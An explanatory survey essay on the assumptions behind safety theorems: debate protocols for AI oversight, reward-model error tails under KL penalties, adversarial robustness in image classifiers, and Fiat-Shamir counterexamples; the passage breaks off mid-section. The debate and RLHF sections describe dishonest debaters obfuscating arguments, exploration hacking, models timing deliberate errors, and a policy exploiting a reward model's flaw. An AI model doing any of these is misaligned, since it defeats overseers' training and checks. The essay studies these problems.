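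Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 sub-claims that must all be true for the overall claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator can consistently assign the overall claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim a probability of 99%. The sub-claim the prover chooses next is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only one percentage point. If the prover obfuscates again in the same way, the error falls to a hundredth of a percentage point, so the prover has almost nothing to gain.

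Both parts of the main result, Theorem 6.1, involve a small reward R = 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors.

- Completeness: if the prover can answer every sub-question and its argument is stable enough, it can earn at least R on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does. The theorem allows exceptions on a small fraction of questions.
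- Soundness: for every strategy the prover might use, some estimator can limit its average reward to R times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. This estimator can be a fairly small circuit that calls the prover as a subroutine.

A prover that is right 90% of the time can therefore earn only slightly more than 0.9R, while an honest one could earn R. If training finds the best strategy for a prover whose estimator always responds well, that prover will answer almost all questions correctly, though this guarantee holds only in the average case.

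### Stability and independent evidence

The estimator can use the same tactic against honest arguments. If all 100 sub-claims are true, it can still say that one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. It is then completely wrong about the overall claim but off by only one percentage point on any sub-claim, so the honest prover gains very little by exposing the error.

The stability condition excludes such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 100.

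A majority vote can be much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong to overturn the result. If the estimator can assign each supporting study at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 0.66. The chance that 17 or more are wrong is then at most 0.66/17, or about 3.9%, so ρ is just under 4. But if only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, a single mistake overturns it. The estimator can then assign a 50% chance to exactly one of them being wrong, so ρ is 50.

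Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally limited the error in each sub-claim's probability given the answers already drawn. The corrected definition used here limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability, so it also covers an estimator that allows for many studies being wrong together.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by offering an unstable argument. However, honest provers may be unable to win with arguments that are correct but unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions that rely on imprecise human judgement, and note that scientists who combine many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

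They also show how to make an unstable argument stable by replacing each human judgement it needs with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If a step rests on one study that is right 90% of the time, the step fails 10% of the time. With 21 such studies and independent errors, the majority is wrong a little more than once in a million cases. A small error about any one study then hardly affects the conclusion.

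However, this makes safety depend on independence. If all 21 studies use the same faulty data, they may all be wrong, and the debate will then reward the wrong answer. The protocol can't detect this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to establish independence some other way, for instance by knowing how the evidence was produced.

### More natural assumptions

Several problems on UK AISI's list of open problems concern these conditions. One is that the soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find it. The proof starts with a crude estimator and corrects it step by step wherever the prover could tell its probabilities from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which generally take exponential time to compute, so the paper says the algorithm "cannot be run". The finished estimator is small only if each round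 has few sub-claims. With q sub-claims, the bound on its size contains a factor of at least 2^(2q), which is about a million for ten sub-claims and more than 10⁵⁹ for 99.

UK AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable here, and asks for natural assumptions that would allow a faster method. One candidate assumption is that people can reliably answer a random sample of the sub-claims that debates reach. Developers could then use those answers to correct the estimator.

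*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that avoids the problem by giving the second debater, Bob, a different job. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he can compute efficiently, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

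Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If her argument has five levels like this, he reaches a false claim at the bottom about once in 1,000 debates, and about 4,700 debates give him a 99% chance of catching her. Checking the whole argument would require examining 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the lowest level. This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

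Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on a given question if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but assumes nothing about how they are related. The need for stability therefore applies to all such protocols, and researchers who want to handle less stable arguments will have to assume something about the structure of human judgement. Bob's random choice is also very close to the simple search that Barnes and Christiano had in mind in 2020 when they wrote that one could trust only small or robust arguments. The newer theorems make that condition precise and show what can be achieved under it, but they still depend on it.

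Most real arguments probably have at least one unstable step. If someone asks whether a drug works, a debater might first take this to mean whether it lowers blood pressure and then cite 99 studies. The vote among the studies may be very stable, but if the patients needed something else, all 99 measure the wrong thing. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, already knows the correct result of such steps. UK AISI thinks it would be more realistic to allow mistakes there but distinguish accidental from deliberate ones, because a debater trying to mislead will choose the mistakes that do the most damage. A theorem that assumes the debater avoids deliberate mistakes might then require less stability, although nobody has yet stated this precisely.

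Independence is also hard to establish. Studies may share data, methods or authors, and an AI that supplies the evidence could make related pieces look separate. A more natural assumption would allow some dependence within known groups. If 21 studies come from three laboratories, and each laboratory's studies are all right or all wrong together, there are only three independent votes. With the same 90% reliability, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, which is far worse than the one in a million for 21 independent studies but better than the 10% for a single study. UK AISI asks whether weaker forms of independence would be enough for stability, and whether debate itself could settle which evidence is independent.

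Human judges create a similar difficulty because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI safety via debate* suggested using several judges, but a majority vote doesn't correct a bias they share. In the comments under UK AISI's research agenda, Irving proposed assuming instead that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of the questions they might be asked. The protocol would check whether an adversary could reverse the result by choosing which questions people get wrong, and report uncertainty if so. Irving acknowledged this is still a big assumption about people, but it is weaker than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

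### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's outline of one based on debate has four main claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly after deployment.
- Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

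The theorems mainly support the claim about rewards. UK AISI calls such results asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will meet some specification if training has enough resources, such as good human data, time and network capacity. It plans to combine theorems with experiments because it thinks that experiments on today's models may not provide strong enough evidence about more capable ones, and that complete formal verification may be too hard.

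A guarantee about an equilibrium helps only if training reaches that equilibrium. A model might prevent this by deliberately avoiding its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

A high rate of correct answers isn't always enough either. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but a capable model might choose when to make them, so their rarity gives little protection. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer matters much, but this won't work where one dishonest answer could be catastrophic. Correct answers can also be harmful. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that debaters can follow the rules honestly and still leak information through the transcript.

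Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether language models could learn prover-estimator debate. They trained small models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text, and used stronger models in place of the human judge. The small models failed to learn it. At the smallest size, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

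Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment seems too weak to show this. The models were very small and could barely produce sensible sub-claims, the debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments. The result does show that a theorem about the best strategies doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find them.

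*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 with language models as judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgements, especially those who were less confident to begin with. For weaker language models, the effect ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy, with no comparable benefit in most settings. This matters because developers may want to use models as judges to save human time. The results for people are encouraging, but they don't rule out biases that a debater could exploit.

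Neither set of experiments measured how stable people's arguments are. UK AISI wants researchers to test this by making small changes to the answers within a debate and seeing how much the conclusion changes. The physics debates of 2020 offer some early, discouraging evidence. Barnes and Christiano drew partial diagrams of two honest arguments, about icebergs and trains, and found about 30 claims in each with less than half of the argument expanded. A mistake in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. These arguments apparently were not stable, though a review of 99 studies may well be.

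## Measuring whether real systems meet the assumptions

Barnes and Christiano's count of claims was a rough test of whether real arguments are stable enough for the debate theorems to apply. Researchers have made more careful measurements for two other sets of theorems, one about training language models and one about classifying images.

### When a penalty on change fails

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it always contains some error. A model that optimises the score hard enough may exploit this error instead of giving better answers. This is an example of Goodhart's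 law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The usual precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from where it started. If the starting model produces output x with probability Q(x) and the trained model with probability P(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero if they behave identically, and it grows as the trained model more often gives outputs that the starting model rarely gave. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

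In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether this penalty can guarantee good results. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the error. The answer depends largely on how quickly the probability of large errors falls as their size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

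For example, suppose that errors are never below 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t². The mean error is 2, and only about one output in 485 million has an error above 22,026. Now let a new policy put 1% of its mass on those outputs, keeping their relative proportions, and scale everything else down slightly to make room. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 × 485,000,000) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.154 − 0.010 = 0.144 nats

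This is a small change, less than the KL divergence of about 0.19 nats from always choosing the higher-scoring of two random outputs. But errors above 22,026 average 44,052, so the mean error rises from 2 to about 442. With larger and rarer errors, an even smaller change is enough. Putting one part in 100,000 of the probability mass on errors above 22 million gives the same mean with a divergence of about 0.0002 nats.

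None of this improves the answers if error and value are independent, because favouring outputs with large errors then leaves the average value unchanged. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that, for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model. If true value is light-tailed, such policies can't be much more useful than the starting model, because a small divergence limits how far a light-tailed average can move. They call this combination of high reward and little added value catastrophic Goodhart.

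The penalty works much better with exponential errors, which exceed t with probability e⁻ᵗ and have a mean of 1. The equally rare errors are those above 20. Putting 1% of the probability on them gives the same divergence of 0.144 nats but raises the mean only to about 1.2. No policy with this divergence can raise the mean above about 1.64.

Light-tailed error (X) is harmless in the long run if it is also independent of value (V). The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If X and V are independent, e^(X/β) doesn't change the distribution of V, so the policy favours valuable outputs as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. Kwa and colleagues proved that average value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that value itself has no upper limit.

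The heavy-tail theorem is an existence result. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on training. Still, if open reward models had heavy-tailed errors, developers would have little reason to trust the penalty.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues therefore measured two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also gave the larger one, Starling 7B, 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic starting point.

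Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs, which would raise average reward far more.

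They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed error. They inferred this from measurements of the whole proxy reward, because they had no true values to subtract from it. Light-tailed reward usually means light-tailed error, but there can be exceptions.

Tail estimates can also be unreliable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested them on toxicity scores for language models' outputs, using an index that is zero for an exponential tail and positive for a heavy one. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the apparent effect was almost entirely chance. Even these values were misleading, because the scores were probabilities, which pile up near 1. When Zhou converted them to log-odds,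 the tails looked light. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted an explicit model of the tail nor checked whether their estimate was stable. Kwa and colleagues' conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is fairly weak.

Developers choose the scale of the reward, so the effect of changing it matters in practice as well as for statistics. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth and tenth power, keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes the tails heavy. They trained a small language model on the new scores with a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true value. As training continued, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed.

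Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's probability more heavily, prevented the collapse. In the worked example, the shift has a KL divergence of 0.144 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 10.8, and making the errors a thousand times larger doesn't reduce the Rényi figure. Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t².

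A simpler remedy is to cap the reward, which makes its tail light by definition. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error if true value is heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for instance, and capped rewards would penalise a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Errors that depend on quality

The measurements left a puzzle. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had shown that optimising a proxy reward too far makes answers worse. One way to optimise is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) summarises their result, true reward then follows a curve of the form

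a + b√(log N) − c log N

This rises until √(log N) = b/(2c) and then falls. The same survey reports that direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, also over-optimises, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data.

But if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, over-optimisation shouldn't happen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, though they allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models may have differed from the open ones. The measurement was useful partly because it made independence the more doubtful of the two assumptions.

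A reward model's errors can depend on the quality of the answers it scores, because the same features can affect both. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model learned to exploit this and kept apologising until its training collapsed. The apologies caused the scoring error and also made the answers worse.

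Dependence between error and true value can also limit the gains from selection when the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed and only middling answers have any error. If that error varies enough, almost all the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. Selecting harder for a high score then stops raising the average true value, which would have grown without limit if the same kind of error had been independent of true value.

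El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved separately that the tail of the error is critical. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and gives a case in which large errors tend to accompany low value. Pushing the proxy up then drives true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail gives no protection in this case.

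Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured this link directly for best-of-N sampling. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the reward model's scores, so that Q(0.99) is the quality of answers that outscore 99% of the others. The average quality of the chosen answer is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

The weight N uᴺ⁻¹ shifts towards u = 1 as N grows. With N = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. The quality of the chosen answer can therefore decline as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere, however accurate the reward model is on average.

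Gui and colleagues proved that when quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it, the effect of increasing N in best-of-N selection depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen answer's quality approaches the maximum. If the error distribution has exponentially decaying tails, quality levels off below the maximum, and if it has heavy tails, quality eventually returns to the average of a random answer. But if the size of normal errors depends on quality, selection eventually favours the quality level with the most variable scores. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, best-of-N ends up worse than choosing at random.

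They then examined 65 pairings of 13 reward models with five kinds of task, using answers whose correctness a program could check. In six pairings, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. One of the reward models was Starling 7B, apparently the same model that Kwa and colleagues found to be light-tailed on chat. On the coding task, choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by about 17 percentage points.

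The spread of a reward model's top scores was worse than guessing at predicting which pairings would fail. Checking whether top-scoring answers were correct predicted failures very well, and so did an ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. This suggests that measuring only the tail of the scores, as Kwa and colleagues had to, misses much of what matters for predicting failure. A better test needs some independent way to tell which answers are good.

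An average over many prompts may also hide large differences between them. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts and found that it varied widely. They measured how densely scores between 0 and 1 cluster near the maximum, which is a different quantity, but the warning about averages probably applies to both.

As of 2026, the theorems about tails are secure, and the evidence suggests that ordinary open reward models mostly don't have heavy-tailed scores. It is less clear how real errors depend on quality and how they grow during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists this growth among the field's most important open problems.

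### Does robustness cost accuracy?

An earlier dispute about image classifiers came closer to being resolved. Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a neural network misclassify it. Training on such altered images makes networks more robust, but it usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argued that this loss of accuracy might be unavoidable, and proved that it is for a synthetic distribution.

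Each input in their distribution belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. The first feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d features is a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η might be 3/√d (0.03 when d is 10,000). Any one of these d features is nearly useless for predicting the class, but their average identifies it more than 99% of the time.

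An attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 here. This is far too little to hide the value of the first feature, but enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature. An attacked input whose first feature is correct therefore looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. Only 5% of ordinary inputs have a wrong first feature, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can misclassify at most a fifth of that 5%. It therefore misclassifies at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look the same, and its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 1/5, or 19%.

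More data can't resolve the conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it comes from the distribution itself. A classifier that relies only on the first feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, and no robust classifier can be much more accurate than that.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they trained simple classifiers on a growing number of weakly informative pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the attack in the synthetic example doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some merit, because reversing the weak features can produce an input that is more likely to belong to the other class, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels are slightly altered.

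Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made this measurable in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. A conflict between accuracy and robustness like the synthetic one requires the classes to overlap or lie very close together. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, an image that an attacker moves by less than r is still closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to every such change.

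They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four common datasets they compared the smallest distance between images of different classes with the size of attack that researchers usually study:

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
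| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In every case the distance is more than twice the attack size, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist. The figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

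Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is still true, but these datasets don't meet its condition. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not inherent. They acknowledge a gap in their argument, because they measured finite collections of images and closer pairs may exist among all the images that could have been included. Such pairs must at least be rare, or some would probably have turned up.

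The measurement also doesn't show how to train such a classifier. Constructing the one in the proof requires knowing every possible image in each class. When Yang and colleagues tested networks trained to be robust, they found large gaps between performance on training images and on new ones.

### How much data does robustness need?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a reason for such gaps, using another synthetic distribution. It has two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points in d dimensions. The centres are on opposite sides of zero, about 1 away from it in a typical coordinate, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). One example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error, but learning one that withstands changes of size ε in every coordinate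 takes roughly ε²√d examples.

A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. The learner averages n examples to estimate the direction from one class to the other, and each coordinate of this estimate contains noise of about d^(1/4)/√n. On ordinary inputs, the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels, leaving a margin of about d in favour of the right class. An attacker can push every coordinate towards the wrong class, so the effects add up and reduce the margin by about ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n. This reduction is smaller than the margin only if n exceeds about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better.

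They also changed their own assumption so that every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier can then undo small changes by rounding each feature to the nearer value, and one example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so rounding should also help on MNIST. Adding a rounding step did greatly reduce the number of images that a robust network needed.

This trick doesn't work on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network of 2018 classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it got 87% of new images right. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that 50,000 training images might be too few.

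Later results fit the prediction fairly well. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and raised the best robust accuracy by more than five percentage points. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74%, using many artificially generated images. Their networks were also larger and trained for longer, so extra data doesn't explain the whole improvement. Yang and colleagues had also narrowed the gap without new data, by randomly switching off parts of the network during training.

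In 2026, little evidence from these benchmarks still supports the claim that a classifier can't be both accurate and robust. Learning one that is both still appears to be difficult, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the problem in learning robust classifiers that generalise well. Schmidt and colleagues' toy model was a better guide than Tsipras and colleagues' to what researchers should try next, but it doesn't predict how many images a real network needs.

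### Conditions that optimisation can break

Both kinds of measurement apply only to the pressure that researchers considered. Yang and colleagues' guarantee for CIFAR-10 covers pixel changes of up to 0.106, half the smallest distance between classes, but not an attacker who rotates the image.

Reward models are harder to test because training pushes a system towards the answers they score highly. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top 0.01% of its scores, where every answer is bad. Best-of-N picks one of these bad answers about 0.3% of the time when N = 32 and 63% of the time when N = 10,000. A test at N = 32 would probably miss the problem. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline in quality at larger N, and they advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers they have tested.

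Training also changes which answers the reward model scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model learns from the starting model's outputs, while the language model's outputs move steadily away from these as it trains. Standard RLHF may then fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but found heavier tails when they trained a policy to exploit one. Kwa and colleagues had allowed for this possibility because their search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

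The same difficulty would affect attempts to measure the conditions of the power-seeking theorems, since weak learners can fail to meet conditions that stronger ones meet. For reward models, developers can repeat the measurement during training, using outputs from the current version of the model being trained. They need a way to judge those outputs correctly without relying on the reward model. A program can do this for many coding tasks, but most other questions require people, and by then the model being trained may have learned to produce answers that look better to human judges than they are.

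## Contrived counterexamples in cryptography and complexity theory

Much of modern cryptography rests on the assumption that hash functions behave like random functions, which cryptographers know is false. In 1998, three cryptographers showed that this assumption can fail badly, but they used schemes that no one would deploy, and their colleagues disagreed for years about whether the result mattered. In 2025, a similar technique worked against a standard protocol.

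### Replacing the examiner with a hash function

In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true by answering unpredictable questions. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) gives the example of a student who has done 100 homework problems and a professor who doesn't want to mark them all. The student locks each answer in a separate box before the professor draws ten numbers from a hat and marks those answers. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten marked answers are right is about 1 in 1,700. A student who knew the ten numbers in advance could pass by solving only those ten problems.

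This convinces the professor but not an onlooker, who can't tell whether the two agreed on the numbers beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the hat with a hash function, a fixed public procedure that scrambles data of any length into a short string that looks random. The student publishes a hash of each answer, which makes it impractical to change the answers later. The student then hashes the whole list of hashes to get the ten numbers. Anyone can repeat the calculation and mark the ten answers without talking to the student. Blockchains use this method, called the Fiat-Shamir transform, to check work they hand to outside computers.

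The transform lets the student cheat in a new way, by slightly altering a wrong answer and hashing again until the ten numbers let it pass. At odds of 1 in 1,700, this would take a computer almost no time, so real protocols make such challenges far rarer. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green considers a protocol in which one of 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges would let a cheat through. After 2⁵⁰ attempts, the chance of hitting that challenge is 2⁻²⁰⁶.

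That calculation treats the hash as perfectly random. The random oracle model makes this assumption explicit by replacing the hash with an imaginary box that returns a random output for each new input and the same output if that input is repeated. Everyone, including the attacker, can query the box, but nobody can look inside. In 1996 David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that the Fiat-Shamir transform is secure in this model.

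A real hash function is a short program that anyone can read. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who set out the random oracle method in 1993, warned that a proof in the random oracle model doesn't guarantee security with a real hash function. Still, many cryptographers believed that such a proof ruled out structural flaws, so that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

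### Schemes designed to fail

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) refuted this belief. In its simplest example, which concerns a single hash function f, a program sends a message m to the box and reveals its secret if the answer equals f(m). A random box almost never returns f(m), but if f replaces the box, the program always reveals its secret.

A designer could avoid this by picking the hash function at random from a large family after fixing the rest of the scheme, since the program then couldn't name the function in advance. The main construction works despite this precaution, because a hash function's description is itself a string that the function can take as input. In outline, the program reveals its secret to anyone who sends a string s describing a hash function whose output on s equals the box's answer to s. If the box is random, nobody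 can find such a string. Once a real function replaces the box, the attacker sends that function's description, and the two answers are the same by definition. Some hash functions take longer to run than the program has time for, so the attacker also sends a short proof that the calculation is correct.

Canetti and colleagues showed that one can alter a scheme for practically any cryptographic purpose so that it remains just as secure in the ideal model but is insecure with every real hash function. They called their own schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same flaw.

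Boaz Barak's 2001 work on another kind of proof led to similar examples for interactive protocols. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, reduce the known attacks to a toy protocol inspired by Barak's. The prover chooses a circuit and claims that it produces a certain output. The verifier accepts if the claim is true or if the circuit outputs a 0 followed by the verifier's random challenge. The second rule is harmless in a live exchange because the prover must choose the circuit before seeing the challenge. After the Fiat-Shamir transform, the challenge is a hash, and the prover can choose a circuit that computes it.

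In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai applied the idea to the transform's original purpose, which was to turn schemes for proving one's identity into digital signatures. Their paper, *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, describes secure identification schemes that the transform turns into insecure signatures, whatever hash function it uses. Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

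These failures concern arguments, protocols that are secure only against provers with limited computing power. For some protocols that are secure against any prover, researchers have since found hash functions that provably make the transform secure. In *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, the transform makes some arguments insecure even against much weaker attackers. These attackers are limited to circuits in which no path from input to output passes through more than a fixed number of gates. The impossibility therefore doesn't depend on a powerful attacker, though it still depends on a protocol designed to fail.

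### The case for ignoring them

In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) reviewed two decades of the model's use and found no evidence that a protocol is weaker in practice because its security proof needs a random oracle. They also gave examples of protocols whose designers had avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the original versions didn't have.

This was reasonable advice on what to deploy, because the counterexamples didn't show that any scheme in use was unsafe, and the alternatives had significant drawbacks. But the lack of natural failures was weaker evidence than it looked, because few people were searching for them and some who relied on the transform had never heard of the contrived failures.

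In 2019 James Bartusek and four co-authors came closer to a natural case by attacking a standard protocol with one non-standard component. In the protocol, designed by Joe Kilian, the prover commits to a long proof and the verifier checks a few random places in it. The commitment uses a second hash function, separate from the Fiat-Shamir hash, which Bartusek and his co-authors designed specially. It is secure by the usual standard, but it can take as input a short proof about what the Fiat-Shamir hash outputs, and a cheating prover can exploit that.

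### A standard protocol fails

In October 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, asked one of those co-authors, Ron Rothblum, to review the draft announcement of a prize for breaking the Fiat-Shamir transform when used with a hash function called Poseidon. Contestants could choose any protocol. Rothblum replied that this was too loose, since cryptographers had known for decades about protocols that fail with every hash function. According to Quanta Magazine, the foundation's cryptographers were unfamiliar with this work. Two of them, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov, then joined Rothblum in looking for a more serious example.

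In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard argument system based on the GKR protocol (Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum). In this system, a prover claims to know a secret input for which a circuit gives a certain output. The verifier keeps only a digest of the circuit, a short string computed from its description. The prover sends the claimed output and a commitment to the secret input before the challenges begin.

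The first challenge tests the output. If there are two output values, they define a line that takes the first value at 0 and the second at 1. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover has to justify the claimed line's value at r. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a false claim passes this challenge only if the claimed and true lines meet at r. With about 2¹²⁸ possible values of r, this practically never happens.

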